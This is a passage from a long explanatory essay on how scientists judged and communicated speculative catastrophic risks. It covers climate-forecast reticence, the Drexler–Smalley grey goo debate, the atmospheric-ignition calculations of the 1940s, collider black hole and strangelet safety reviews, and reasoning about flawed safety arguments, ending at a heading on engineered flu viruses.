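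Political attacks cannot fully explain climate scientists' caution, because geologists have resisted dramatic ideas where no industry or party had a stake. In the 1980s many were slow to accept that a meteorite had killed the dinosaurs, partly because they were used to explaining the past by gradual change. Brysse and colleagues trace this caution to the ordinary values of science, such as restraint and detachment, and to statistical conventions that treat a false alarm as worse than a missed discovery. They suspect it is stronger in large groups that must reach a consensus. If so, TTAPS's high forecasts are compatible with this explanation of the IPCC's low ones, since TTAPS was a team of five with a message to publicise.

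The evidence for a general bias is suggestive but thin. Brysse and colleagues relied on a handful of comparisons, some of which used the same data and most of which covered less than twenty years. They also counted carbon dioxide emissions, which were then tracking the IPCC's highest scenarios, as a sign of underestimation, but emissions have since grown more slowly than in those scenarios. Some errors have been overestimates. Besides the 1990 report, several models prepared for the IPCC's 2021 report produced more warming than the historical record supports, and the IPCC adjusted its forecasts to allow for this. The case for least drama is stronger for ice and sea level than for temperature.

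In *Is scientific reticence hindering climate understanding?*, published in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Spratt (2025) returned to Hansen's complaint and cited newer research on thawing permafrost and a possible collapse of Atlantic currents. Ross made a similar point in reply to a climate scientist from Los Alamos, who told the National Academies committee in 2023 that scientists needed to be "very even handed" about nuclear winter. Ross argued that preferring moderate estimates to severe ones, whatever the evidence, is itself a kind of partiality. The same is true of preferring severe estimates. Researchers can eventually detect either preference in a forecast of global warming by measuring temperature and sea level, but they can test a forecast of nuclear winter only in parts, for example by burning materials and measuring the soot.

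## Nanotechnology and the fear of self-replicating machines

"Grey goo" is a name for hypothetical microscopic machines that copy themselves out of control and consume all life on Earth. The engineer Eric Drexler introduced the idea to the public in 1986 to warn about a technology he was also promoting. Nobody had built any of his machines, so people argued about whether they were possible at all. In the dispute over nuclear winter, the bombs and cities undoubtedly existed, and the disagreement was about how much smoke a war would produce. Scientists who wanted money for more modest research benefited from the excitement about Drexler's vision, then disowned that vision when it began to frighten people.

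### Drexler's assemblers

Drexler was a research affiliate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology when he published *Engines of Creation* (1986). The book describes assemblers, machines smaller than a living cell that would build things by holding reactive molecules in exact positions until they bonded. Chemists usually mix molecules and rely on random collisions to bring the right ones together. An assembler would instead use a tiny arm that followed instructions stored on a molecular tape. Living cells already build proteins from genetic instructions, and Drexler thought engineers could do something similar with stronger materials. According to Baum's summary in *Nanotechnology* (2003), Drexler imagined people making almost anything without pollution, becoming nearly immortal, and settling the solar system.

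A single assembler would be useless. If it placed a million atoms a second, it would need more than a trillion years to make a one-kilogram object. Drexler therefore wanted assemblers to build more assemblers. His calculation, which Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, reprint, starts with a replicator made of a billion atoms. At a million atoms a second, it copies itself in 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes. Both machines then make copies, so after *n* rounds there are 2^*n* of them. If the atoms weigh about as much as carbon atoms, the total mass grows like this:

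| Rounds of copying | Time | Total mass |
|---|---|---|
| 36 | 10 hours | About a milligram (68 billion machines) |
| 66 | 18 hours | More than a tonne |
| 108 | 30 hours | More than all living things on Earth |
| 138 | 38 hours | More than the Earth |

If self-replicating machines multiplied unchecked, they would be almost invisible for the first ten hours, and less than a day later it would be too late to save anything. Drexler pointed out that they would run out of raw materials long before they outweighed the planet. But he also thought that replicators tough enough to survive outdoors might feed on living things and could "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days".

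### Heat, sulphur and wind

The most detailed early analysis of grey goo came from Robert Freitas, who worked at the nanotechnology company Zyvex and shared Drexler's hopes. In *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy* (2000), he calculated that replicators copying themselves every 100 seconds could in theory consume the biosphere in about two hours. He then worked out what would slow them down.

The need for sulphur could limit how fast self-replicating nanomachines multiply. Published designs contained about 4 to 8% sulphur by weight, while the human body contains only 0.2%. Collecting enough of it could make copying up to 41 times slower, although a designer might find a substitute. Distance would also limit how fast the machines spread. Drifting on the wind from a single place, they would take about a month to cover the globe, but if released at a million evenly spaced sites, they would take only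 40 minutes.

Waste heat is the hardest limit to avoid. Freitas assumed that turning living matter into machines would release about 100 million joules per kilogram. The world contains roughly 5 × 10^15 kilograms of living matter, so converting all of it would release 5 × 10^23 joules. The Earth can get rid of extra heat only by becoming warmer and radiating more. In Freitas's model, a planet 4 °C warmer radiates about 10^16 more watts. At that rate, shedding the heat would take 5 × 10^7 seconds, or roughly 20 months. Faster conversion would heat the surface more, and conversion in around 12 days would bring it to the boiling point of water. Drexler's "matter of days" was therefore too short unless the machines were far more efficient than Freitas assumed. Machines that produced a thousandth of the waste heat could finish the last round of copying in about 1,000 seconds, but Freitas knew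 of no design that efficient.

Freitas concluded that people could detect grey goo early by its heat, and that such complicated machines were very unlikely to arise by accident. These conclusions do not rule out a catastrophe, because twenty months is not long to invent a defence, and the defences he had in mind required nanotechnology as advanced as the attacker's.

### The initiative and the essay

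Drexler's ideas spread well beyond his readers after 1989, when IBM researchers spelled out the company's name with 35 xenon atoms. Time's *The engines of creation* describes how nanotechnology then moved from a circle of enthusiasts into research laboratories. Richard Smalley, a Rice University chemist who shared a Nobel Prize in 1996 for discovering ball-shaped carbon molecules, later told Drexler that reading *Engines of Creation* in 1991 had led him into nanotechnology. The Los Angeles Times' *Scientists Pursue an Atomic Bricklayer* reports that Smalley gave the keynote speech at a 1997 conference of the Foresight Institute, which Drexler had co-founded.

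By then Smalley was campaigning for a national research programme. In January 2000 President Clinton announced the National Nanotechnology Initiative, which coordinates and funds research at federal agencies. Clinton spoke of materials ten times stronger than steel and of fitting the Library of Congress into a device the size of a sugar cube. He did not mention assemblers, but an official brochure from the previous year had a Drexlerian title, *Shaping the World Atom by Atom*. The New Atlantis (2004), a magazine sympathetic to Drexler, argued that politicians thought they were investing in his vision, and would have given less if they had known only about the industry's modest plans, such as stain-resistant trousers. If so, the promise attracted money for work that would not fulfil it, which the sociology of expectations allows for.

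According to the National Nanotechnology Initiative's own figures, federal spending on nanotechnology rose from about $270 million in 2000 to $464 million in 2001 and $1.2 billion in 2005. About $35 million of the 2005 total, or 3%, paid for research on health, safety and the environment. Even that figure may be too high. Andrew Maynard, a physicist who advised a project on nanotechnology at the Woodrow Wilson Center in Washington, reviewed the projects and counted only about $11 million a year as highly relevant to risk.

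In April 2000, three months after Clinton's announcement, *Wired* published *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000), a long essay by Bill Joy, the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems. Joy warned that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology might make humans an endangered species. He traced his alarm to a 1998 meeting with the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expected these technologies to transform humanity for the better. Joy accepted much of Kurzweil's forecast but drew the opposite conclusion. He reasoned that a replicating machine can multiply, unlike a bomb, which explodes once, and that a small group might one day be able to make such a machine without rare materials or a large factory. He proposed that people give up some kinds of research altogether.

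Joy feared the technology because he believed its promoters' claims, and his essay brought the idea of grey goo to a much larger audience. His standing in the industry made him hard to dismiss as an enemy of technology, although some people tried. In *Promise and Peril*, Kurzweil (2000) replied that the developments were inevitable and called for ethical guidelines and oversight. The Foresight Institute had already drafted guidelines under which replicators would depend on a fuel or ingredient not found in nature, much like Brenner's weakened bacteria.

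Fiction and politics also spread the fear. According to University of Toronto Magazine, Michael Crichton drew on grey goo for *Prey*, a 2002 novel about swarms of tiny evolving robots that infect people. In Britain, newspapers linked Prince Charles to grey goo after he raised concerns about nanotechnology in 2003, though he later said he had never used the phrase and did not believe in the idea. The ETC Group, a Canadian campaigning organisation, called for a moratorium on the commercial production of new nanomaterials.

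### Fat fingers and sticky fingers

Smalley saw Joy's warning as a threat to the new initiative. The Foresight Institute's *Richard Smalley derides concept of nanobots* reproduces his contribution to an official report on the social effects of nanotechnology. In it, he called self-replicating robots "an impossible, childish fantasy". He urged readers not to let this "nightmare dream" scare them away from nanotechnology and said the initiative should go forward.

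Smalley gave his technical reasons in *Of Chemistry, Love and Nanobots*, published in Scientific American in September 2001. When an arm pushes an atom into place, the atom interacts with all its neighbours, so Smalley argued that a machine would need an additional arm to control each of them. In his account, arms made of atoms are too fat to fit in the reaction space, which is about a nanometre (a millionth of a millimetre) across. They are also too sticky, since an atom that bonds to an arm may not come off at the right spot. His answer to when such robots would arrive was "never". Finney (2001), who posted excerpts to a mailing list, remarked that people who had followed Smalley's criticisms would find little new in the article, but it gave those criticisms the authority of a Nobel laureate in a popular magazine.

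Drexler replied in an open letter, which *Chemical & Engineering News* published in December 2003 with three further letters. He said that he had never proposed fingers that grip single atoms. An assembler would hold a whole reactive molecule, whose atoms stay attached to one another on their own, and bring it to the place where it should react. Enzymes and ribosomes, which carry out reactions and build proteins in cells, also work without fingers. This was a good answer to the "fat fingers" objection, but Drexler was partly to blame for the misunderstanding, because his 1986 book had described an arm building things "atom by atom (or group by group)".

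Smalley then changed his argument. If assemblers worked like enzymes, he said, they would need water and could not make steel, silicon or anything else that cells cannot make. Drexler answered that he meant factories with computers, conveyor belts and no liquid, rather than artificial cells. Holding the molecules in position, he said, would replace the enzyme by preventing unwanted encounters. In his last letter, Smalley agreed that pushing two molecules together would cause a reaction, but "most of the time it won't be the reaction you want". He had seen no convincing evidence that more than a very few reactions would work reliably.

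Smalley's claim about water was wrong. Chemists carry out many precise reactions in other liquids or in gases, and some enzymes work in organic solvents. In a letter of June 2004, reproduced in the Foresight Institute's *Drexler challenges opponents of nanotechnology*, Drexler said he had found scientists who agreed with Smalley's conclusion but none who would defend the argument about water. Smalley had much better grounds for doubting the list of reactions, because Drexler had calculations and analogies with known chemistry but could not point to a machine that had built anything in this way, let alone a copy of itself.

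Smalley ended by describing a talk to about 700 schoolchildren near Houston. The pupils had written essays beforehand. Of the 30 who wrote the best ones, nearly half assumed that self-replicating robots were possible, and most were deeply worried. "You and people around you have scared our children," Smalley told Drexler. This complaint about the idea's effects could be fair only if the danger was unreal, which was the point in dispute. Drexler had also used the danger to argue for research. He wrote that failing to develop molecular manufacturing, his later name for the technology, would amount to "unilateral disarmament" in a competitive world. Both men wanted the government to spend more on nanotechnology, and neither wanted a moratorium.

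### Defining the field without Drexler

Two days after the exchange appeared, President Bush signed the 21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act, which authorised $3.7 billion over four years. An earlier version of the bill had called for a study of whether molecular manufacturing, which Drexler promoted, was feasible. In the final act, Congress asked instead for a study of "molecular self-assembly", in which molecules come together without anything to position them, a process chemists already knew worked. The act also listed self-replicating machines, which Drexler had warned about, among the subjects for a separate study of responsible development.

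Mark Modzelewski, who led the industry's lobby group, dismissed Drexler's ideas as fantasies. Scientists and conference organisers also distanced themselves from Drexler. *What happened to nanotechnology* describes a 2003 conference on the technology's implications whose organisers wanted Drexler to attend but met resistance from academics. Europeans had recently turned against genetically modified food, and many people in nanotechnology feared the same reaction.

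The British government asked the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering for advice. Their July 2004 report found no evidence in peer-reviewed literature that self-replicating nanomachines were possible, and no interest among mainstream scientists or companies in building them. It gave far more attention to nanoparticles, tiny pieces of ordinary substances that manufacturers already used in products such as sunscreen. It recommended that regulators treat nanoparticles as new chemicals and that people avoid releasing them into the environment until more was known.

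Drexler also tried to separate his vision from grey goo. In June 2004 he and Chris Phoenix, of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, published a paper on safe manufacturing which argued that molecular manufacturing did not need free-living replicators, according to *Nanotechnology pioneer slays 'grey goo' myths (2004)*. The machinery could sit inside a factory, unable to move or live off natural materials. A factory could still build another factory, so production could double repeatedly, but only while people supplied the materials. Phoenix and Drexler wanted a ban on anything resembling a dangerous replicator, but thought that weapons made with the technology were a more serious danger.

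The paper did not bring Drexler back into the field. In *Expectations and the Emergence of Nanotechnology* (2007), the social scientist Cynthia Selin traced how scientists and officials who had benefited from his vision of the distant future later distanced themselves from it to make the field respectable. They were competing to define "nanotechnology", and therefore to decide which research deserved funding. Sarah Kaplan and Joanna Radin gave the magazines a larger role in *Bounding an emerging technology* (2011), arguing that editors turned a complicated set of uncertainties into a contest between the opposing views of Drexler and Smalley, which attracted readers and influenced policy. Smalley had the last word in *Chemical & Engineering News*, which the American Chemical Society publishes.

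### Scientific judgment or a protected budget

Chemists had good reason not to spend much on assemblers. Drexler wanted a coordinated engineering programme, but in 2003 nobody had demonstrated the basic reactions it would depend on. The physicist Richard Jones, a sympathetic critic, identified six practical obstacles in 2005 and saw little progress on them two decades later. In *The slow road to digital matter*, published on Soft Machines, Jones rejects the claim by Drexler's supporters that a conservative establishment blocked the technology. He points out that proving a Nobel laureate wrong is an excellent way to make a career, and that researchers in China had no obligation to follow either side of an American dispute. Britain's physical sciences research council did award about $3 million in 2008 for experiments to test proposals by Freitas and Ralph Merkle, another advocate.

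Jones thinks that Drexler also drew the wrong lesson from biology. Inside a cell, water molecules constantly knock everything about and surfaces stick together strongly. Cells exploit this by using flexible molecules that assemble themselves, and the most successful nanotechnology has done the same, including the fatty particles that carried genetic material in some Covid vaccines. *Nanotechnology (1995)*, an online notebook updated in July 2026 by a writer who found the book convincing around 1990, reaches a similar verdict but gives Drexler more credit. It suggests that practical nanotechnology would have come later or not at all without his vision.

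Scientific doubt does not fully explain Smalley's position, though. In the same short text, he linked his denial to the initiative's future and went from saying that nobody knew how to build assemblers to saying that nobody ever could. Drexler teased him with his own earlier remark that scientists who call something impossible are probably wrong. An independent study would have cost almost nothing compared with the initiative's $3.7 billion, and people confident of their chemistry should have welcomed one. In 2006, a National Academies committee examined the question, found that nobody could yet predict how fast or reliable such manufacturing might become, and recommended funding experiments.

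The decision not to fund a large assembler programme was therefore sound on the evidence, but the insistence that assemblers were impossible looks more like an attempt to protect a budget. Like Rutherford's dismissal of atomic power as "moonshine", it was an overstated rebuttal of hype. It also left the public to choose between two confident men when nobody knew whether assemblers were possible.

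### Carbon atoms on silicon

Experiments have since answered part of the question. According to a scientist's biography in Somewhereville's *Frontiers of Longevity Science*, some of the leading advocates took their work into a private company, now called CBN Nano Technologies, which the Canadian Bank Note Company bought in 2017. In May 2026 its researchers, including Freitas and Merkle, reported that they had built small carbon structures by mechanical positioning. The Canadian government paid for part of the work.

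In *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM* (2026), Cowie, Deimert and colleagues worked at −269 °C with a scanning tunnelling microscope, which detects single atoms by the tiny current between two surfaces. One surface held tall molecules, each with a pair of carbon atoms at its tip, capped by an iodine atom. The other surface, positioned above the molecules, was a flat silicon chip coated with hydrogen. The researchers removed two hydrogen atoms from the chip to make a reactive spot, knocked the iodine off a molecule, and lined up the molecule with the spot. They then switched off the voltage and moved the surfaces together in steps of 50 trillionths of a metre. When they pulled the surfaces apart, the carbon pair stayed on the chip.

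This worked in 184 of 197 attempts, or 93%. The team placed nine pairs in the shape of an X, and added second pairs on top of earlier ones to make chains of four carbon atoms. A companion paper, *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication* (Blue, Morin and colleagues, 2026), covers removing atoms as well as adding them. For these reactions, the results contradict Smalley's claim that pushing molecules together without a liquid would usually produce the wrong reaction.

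He may still be right that the list is short. The experiments used one kind of tool molecule, which had to be replaced after giving up its carbon, and a large instrument that people had to operate. At 93% reliability, the chance of completing 100 steps without a mistake is about one in 1,400, and Drexler's replicator required a billion atoms. Engineers could improve the reliability or correct mistakes, and Biostasis' *Mechanosynthesis*, an advocate's newsletter, notes that Drexler never denied the need for error correction and automation. But all of this is far from a machine that copies itself, and further still from one that could live on leaves and soil. Grey goo remains a philosophical possibility, with no known way to make it. In *Techno-pipe dreams*, the science writer Philip Ball compares grey goo with today's fear of superintelligent AI and treats the original nanotechnology boom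 as a warning against believing Silicon Valley's promises.

### The hazards of nanoparticles

Smalley called runaway robots "a silly concern" in remarks reproduced in the Foresight Institute's *Richard Smalley comments on runaway replicators*, and predicted that more substantive worries would emerge as the technology grew. One such worry involved carbon nanotubes, the main subject of his own research. In 2008 researchers in Edinburgh injected nanotubes into the abdomens of mice and found that long, straight ones caused asbestos-like inflammation, while short or tangled ones did not. In 2014 the World Health Organization's cancer agency classified one type of nanotube as possibly carcinogenic to humans, and found too little evidence to classify the others.

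The risk depends heavily on the particle and how people are exposed to it. Workers who breathe in loose nanotubes face a more plausible danger than people who own tennis rackets with nanotubes fixed in the frame. Regulators also disagree about the same evidence. The European Union banned titanium dioxide, a white pigment that contains some nanoparticles, from food in 2022 because its experts could not rule out damage to DNA. American regulators still allow it. In 2025 the EU's highest court upheld the annulment of a separate decision to label some titanium dioxide powders as a suspected cause of cancer when inhaled.

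## Particle colliders and the fear of black holes

A particle collider smashes beams of particles together at almost the speed of light so that physicists can study what comes out. Critics of two colliders, one on Long Island and one near Geneva, feared that the collisions might create something that would consume the Earth. Unlike grey goo, which nobody knew how to build, these machines were real, so physicists had to say how sure they were that it was safe to switch them on. An earlier generation of physicists had faced the same question about the atomic bomb.

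### Setting fire to the air

At a small meeting of physicists in Berkeley, California, in 1942, Edward Teller asked what an atomic explosion would do to the air. Nitrogen nuclei can release energy when they fuse. If a bomb made enough of them fuse, the heat might ignite the surrounding air, and the fire might spread across the world. Hans Bethe, who later led the theoretical work on the bomb, described what followed in a 1991 interview, printed in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* (Horgan, 2015). Robert Oppenheimer, soon to direct the Los Alamos laboratory, called it "a terrible possibility" and went to tell his superior, Arthur Compton. Bethe calculated that the reaction was incredibly unlikely and soon convinced the others. Before the first test in July 1945, Enrico Fermi jokingly took bets on whether the atmosphere would catch fire.

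Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the reasoning in a secret report in August 1946, a year after the bombing of Hiroshima. A fire can spread only if the burning air gains energy from fusion faster than it loses it. Hot electrons radiate energy quickly, and most of it escapes because air is transparent. They deliberately exaggerated the danger by assuming that nitrogen fuses far more readily than it probably does, and still found that the losses exceeded the gains at every temperature. They were troubled that the margin narrowed in extremely hot air, but no bomb then under consideration could heat enough air that much. They ended by admitting a "distant probability" that the air might burn in some more complicated way, and called for further work.

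The report gave no figure for the risk, but one became famous after the novelist Pearl Buck published an interview with Compton in *The American Weekly* in 1959. According to Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*, Buck wrote that Compton had decided to go ahead only if calculations put the chance of catastrophe below three in a million. The calculated chance was supposedly slightly lower. (Horgan gives the figure as one in three million.) In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, the physicist Adrian Kent (2003) could not see how any meaningful calculation had produced such a number. Bethe told Kent through a colleague that Compton had probably made it up "off the top of his head", and that it was "far, far too large". But Kent knew of no attempt by Compton to correct the article, and inferred that Compton had considered such a risk just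 about acceptable in wartime.

Some experts worried about how the reasoning would look to outsiders. Before an underwater test in 1946, the Nobel prizewinner Percy Bridgman wrote to Bethe to ask whether the sea might ignite. Bridgman admitted he knew little nuclear physics, but doubted that anyone had enough imagination to foresee what would happen in such unfamiliar conditions. He most feared that people would turn against science if they learned that physicists had run such a risk on a flimsy argument.

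### A letter to *Scientific American*

Brookhaven National Laboratory on Long Island built the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) to smash gold nuclei together and briefly recreate the kind of matter that filled the early universe. After *Scientific American* described the machine in "A Little Big Bang" in March 1999, worried readers wrote in. One of them, Walter Wagner, asked whether it could make a miniature black hole that would sink to the centre of the Earth and consume the planet within minutes. Wagner had calculated that RHIC was too weak for this, but pointed out that the calculations might be wrong.

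The magazine printed the letter in July with a reply by the physicist Frank Wilczek. *Dangerous Ion Colliding Experiment?* (Held, 1999) reproduces both. Wilczek wrote that scientists must take such possibilities seriously, as Fermi and others had done with the atmosphere. He dismissed black holes as not credible, because the collisions would come nowhere near producing strong gravity. He then raised a danger that Wagner had not mentioned, the "speculative but quite respectable possibility" that RHIC would create strangelets, tiny pieces of a new form of matter, which might in theory transform the ordinary matter around them. But he thought this doomsday scenario was "not plausible" either.

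Johnson (2009), in *The Black Hole Case*, finds it ironic that Wilczek, a physicist trying to calm one fear, seems to have started another. The scholar Robert Crease, quoted by Mirsky, in *End of the World [1999 Edition]*, pointed out that Wilczek had called black holes incredible but strangelets merely not plausible, which sounded like a weaker denial. On 18 July the *Sunday Times* of London ran the headline "Big Bang machine could destroy Earth", with an editorial that accused scientists of acting first and asking questions later. Jonathan Leake, who wrote the article, defended it in Physics World's *Newspaper heightens collider fears* (1999), saying that it quoted physicists who thought the risk was small. One reporter asked Brookhaven whether the collider had made a black hole that swallowed John F. Kennedy Jr.'s plane, which had just crashed off the coast of Massachusetts.

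Brookhaven's director, John Marburger, replied the next day that responsible scientists had found "no chance" of a disaster. He announced in the same statement that experts would write a report on each disaster scenario. A worried father named Michael Parks wrote to the laboratory to ask why it needed a report if there was no chance. According to Park (1999), in *What's New*, Marburger had wanted a paper explaining why nobody should worry, rather than an investigation. Wilczek was one of the report's four authors. Another was Robert Jaffe, who had helped develop the theory of strangelets and had already told *Newsday* that the idea of a catastrophe was "preposterous". They were well qualified, but they had already made up their minds. Marburger thought the publicity had done more good than harm, because reporters who called about the end of the world learned about RHIC.

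### Strangelets and the Moon

Protons and neutrons are made of smaller particles called up and down quarks. Particles that contain a heavier type, the strange quark, normally decay within about a billionth of a second. But some theorists have speculated that matter made of all three types in roughly equal numbers might be more stable than ordinary nuclei. If so, a small lump of this matter, called a strangelet, might absorb one nucleus after another and eventually convert the whole planet into the same matter.

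*Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, by Jaffe, Busza and colleagues, gives four conditions that would all have to hold for strange matter to cause a disaster at RHIC. Strange matter would have to be stable in bulk. Pieces small enough for a collider to make, called strangelets, would have to survive for a while. The collider would have to make one. Its stable form would have to be negatively charged, since nuclei are positively charged and would repel a positive strangelet. The reviewers considered each condition unlikely and knew of no good reason to expect either of the last two.

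They also looked for evidence in nature. Cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, include iron nuclei, and the Moon has iron on its surface and no atmosphere to shield it. Iron nuclei have collided there about 60 billion times a second, or 10^28 times in all, at energies at least as high as those of an older Brookhaven accelerator, and the Moon has survived. But a strangelet created by a cosmic ray would be moving fast and might break apart before it could do harm. Two beams that meet head-on could leave a strangelet almost at rest.

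In *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, Dar, De Rujula and Heinz (1999) therefore considered cosmic rays that collide with each other in space. Any slow strangelets from these collisions would end up in newly forming stars and make them explode. Since astronomers see only a few exploding stars per galaxy in a thousand years, Dar and colleagues calculated that the chance of a catastrophe in RHIC's planned ten years was below two in 100 million. They concluded that RHIC was safe "beyond reasonable doubt". This argument also has a gap, because a strangelet might last long enough to destroy the Earth but decay before it could reach a star. Jaffe and colleagues relied mainly on theory, and said that no evidence from nature could satisfy someone willing to assume arbitrarily strange physics.

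### Expected deaths

Kent objected to the level of risk the physicists called safe, not to their theory. A risk of two in 100 million, multiplied by the six billion people then alive, comes to 120 expected deaths, and no government would have allowed an experiment that was certain to kill 120 bystanders. Dar and colleagues had also written that it would be safe to run RHIC for 500 million years. That is equivalent to 50 million ten-year runs, so their limit was consistent with a high probability of destroying the Earth in that time.

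The first version of the Brookhaven review was more careless. It said that a limit of about one in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error". After Kent complained, the reviewers removed the phrase and said they were not trying to decide what risk was acceptable. Kent understood that the government had authorised the experiments based partly on the first version, which was still on Brookhaven's website in 2003.

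All these figures are upper limits rather than estimates. They are the largest risks consistent with the survival of the Moon and stars. Kent agreed that the true risk was probably zero, but he thought a limit should be low enough to be reassuring even if the risk were exactly that high. As he read it, British policy on radioactive waste did not accept a yearly risk above one in a million of killing about five people. Applied to the whole human population, the same standard would require a risk well below 10^−15 a year, even without counting future generations.

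Alvaro de Rujula, who led a panel on the question for CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, told *New Scientist* that it was "absurd" to multiply such a probability by the world's population. Yet risk analysts usually compare dangers this way. A better objection is that physics has benefits to weigh against the risk. Kent partly accepted this, but replied that nobody at Brookhaven had made that case; they had said the risk was negligible.

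### Black holes at CERN

CERN's Large Hadron Collider (LHC), near Geneva, revived the alarm because it would reach much higher energies. If gravity works as Einstein described, the LHC is far too weak to make a black hole. But some theorists had proposed that space has extra dimensions too small to notice, and that gravity might be much stronger at those scales. According to *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016), these advances in string theory undermined the assumptions behind Wilczek's 1999 reassurance.

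Physicists also argued that a microscopic black hole should vanish almost instantly, because Stephen Hawking had calculated in the 1970s that black holes give off radiation and shrink. However, nobody had observed this radiation, and in 2001 two physicists suggested using colliders to test for it. Critics reasonably asked whether the Earth's safety should depend on a prediction that the collider might be used to test.

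CERN's safety report, *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008), therefore returned to cosmic rays. More than 3 × 10^22 cosmic rays with at least the energy of an LHC collision have hit the Earth, equivalent to about 100,000 complete LHC programmes. The report also used measurements from RHIC to argue that strangelets were even less likely at the LHC, because collisions that hot would be very unlikely to produce them.

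Speed was again the difficulty for black holes. One made by a cosmic ray would be moving very fast. The Earth would stop it if it had an electric charge. A neutral one could pass straight through, whereas one made at the LHC might be slow enough to stay.

Giddings and Mangano (2008), in *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*, assumed that microscopic black holes were both stable and neutral, which contradicts basic principles of quantum physics, and calculated how fast they would grow. Their growth rate depends on the distance below which extra dimensions make gravity stronger. If that distance is less than about 20 nanometres, a black hole inside the Earth would grow too slowly to matter before the Sun died. If it is more than about 1.5 nanometres, cosmic rays would have made black holes that destroyed white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough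 to stop even fast, neutral black holes. But astronomers know of such stars that are at least a billion years old. The two ranges overlap, so no distance would make the black holes dangerous to the Earth but harmless to the stars.

Despite these arguments, Wagner and a co-plaintiff, Luis Sancho, asked a federal court in Hawaii in March 2008 to stop the LHC. The judge dismissed the case that September for lack of jurisdiction, without ruling on the physics. One newspaper report carried the headline *'World will not end,' probably* (The Herald). In it, the project leader, Lyn Evans, said that a "huge army of scientists" was sleeping soundly.

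### When the safety argument is wrong

A calculation of risk is only as good as the reasoning behind it. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, showed how much this matters when the calculated risk is tiny. Let *X* be the catastrophe and *A* the statement that the safety argument is sound. Since *A* is either true or false, the probability of *X* is the chance that *A* is true and *X* happens, plus the chance that *A* is false and *X* happens. Each of these is a conditional probability multiplied by the probability of the condition:

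P(*X*) = P(*X*|*A*) P(*A*) + P(*X*|not *A*) P(not *A*)

A safety report gives only P(*X*|*A*), the chance of catastrophe if its argument is sound. Suppose that this is one in a billion, that the argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and that a flawed argument would leave a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe. The possible flaw then adds one in a million to the risk, making the total about a thousand times higher than the report's figure. Lowering that figure from one in a billion to zero would hardly change the total.

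A second argument for safety helps much more, provided that it does not share the first one's weaknesses. With the same numbers, the total depends on how likely both arguments are to fail together:

| Safety arguments | Chance that all are flawed | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| One | 1 in 1,000 | About 1 in a million |
| Two, and when the first is flawed the second is flawed one time in ten | 1 in 10,000 | About 1 in 10 million |
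| Two, fully independent | 1 in a million | About 2 in a billion |

Ord and colleagues praised Giddings and Mangano for supplying several arguments. If black holes do not evaporate, they probably cannot lose their electric charge either, because both processes depend on similar physics. In that case the Earth would have stopped the charged black holes that cosmic rays made, and its survival shows that they are harmless. If this reasoning also fails, there is still the evidence from dense stars.

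Flawed arguments are common even when a lot depends on them. The designers of the 1954 bomb test that Sagan cited in the nuclear winter debate had overlooked the reactions of lithium-7, which supplied most of the energy. In 2005, when RHIC had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out a flaw in the collider reviews too. Observers will always find that their own planet has survived, however often such disasters destroy planets, so the Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for this and still put the risk from colliders below one in a trillion per year.

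The correction also shows why the formula is hard to apply. A flaw in a safety argument does not create a danger, and nobody knows how to estimate P(*X*|not *A*), the chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed, as Ord and colleagues admitted. For illustration, they supposed that society would accept 1,000 expected deaths from the LHC and that the safety case had only a one-in-10,000 chance of being flawed. P(*X*|not *A*) would then have to be below 0.15%, and they thought it too bold to assume this without further argument. A physicist could answer that most speculative particles turn out not to exist, and that a mistake in a paper about white dwarfs would not make stable black holes any more likely. This is a good reason to choose a figure far below 0.15%, but the choice would rest on judgment, whereas estimates for reactors could draw on records of broken pumps and valves.

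### "Tiny" or "zero"

Physicists who spoke to the public had to choose between calling the risk tiny and calling it zero. Those who gave a number invited people to multiply it by the world's population to get an expected death toll, even though the number was a poor measure of the risk. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), Michelangelo Mangano spoke at an Oxford conference of probabilities below 10^−40. The chance of an error in the argument must be far greater than that.

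Admitting that the risk was not strictly zero caused a different problem. Quantum physics gives almost any event some probability. *Apocalypse by Particle Accelerator* (jdrouin, 2008) quotes the physicist Nima Arkani-Hamed as saying that the LHC "might make dragons that might eat us up". He was joking about how little such possibilities mean, but a literal-minded reader could take the remark as an admission of danger. Lloyd Lueptow argued in the newsletter of *Skeptic* magazine that when the Earth is at stake, the only acceptable risk is zero. No experiment could meet that standard, because no argument for its safety is certain to be sound.

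Marburger's "no chance" was a fair summary of P(*X*|*A*), since the known laws of physics provide no way for the disaster to happen, but it claimed too much as a statement about P(*X*). He could have said that physicists knew of no way for RHIC to harm the Earth, that several separate lines of evidence supported this, and that they could not put a number on the chance that all of them were mistaken. This would have made a less striking headline than "tiny" or "zero", but it would have answered Parks's question about why the laboratory wanted a report.

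Despite the alarm, RHIC began collisions in 2000 and the LHC reached high energies in 2010. Experiments at the LHC have looked for microscopic black holes and found none. This is better evidence than the Earth's survival because it counts against the theories that predicted such black holes. In *Possibility of hypothetical stable micro black hole production*, Sokolov and Pshirkov (2016) have already repeated the safety analysis for a proposed collider with about seven times the LHC's design energy, again using white dwarfs and neutron stars.

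## Engineered flu viruses and mirror bacteria

The bird flu virus that caused alarm in 2011 was real, unlike the particles that critics of colliders feared, which probably cannot exist. Two groups of virologists had already altered the virus to spread through the air between mammals, and governments had to decide what to do about the results. In 2024 other biologists warned about mirror bacteria, which nobody was likely to be able to make for at least ten years.

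### "Very bad news, indeed"

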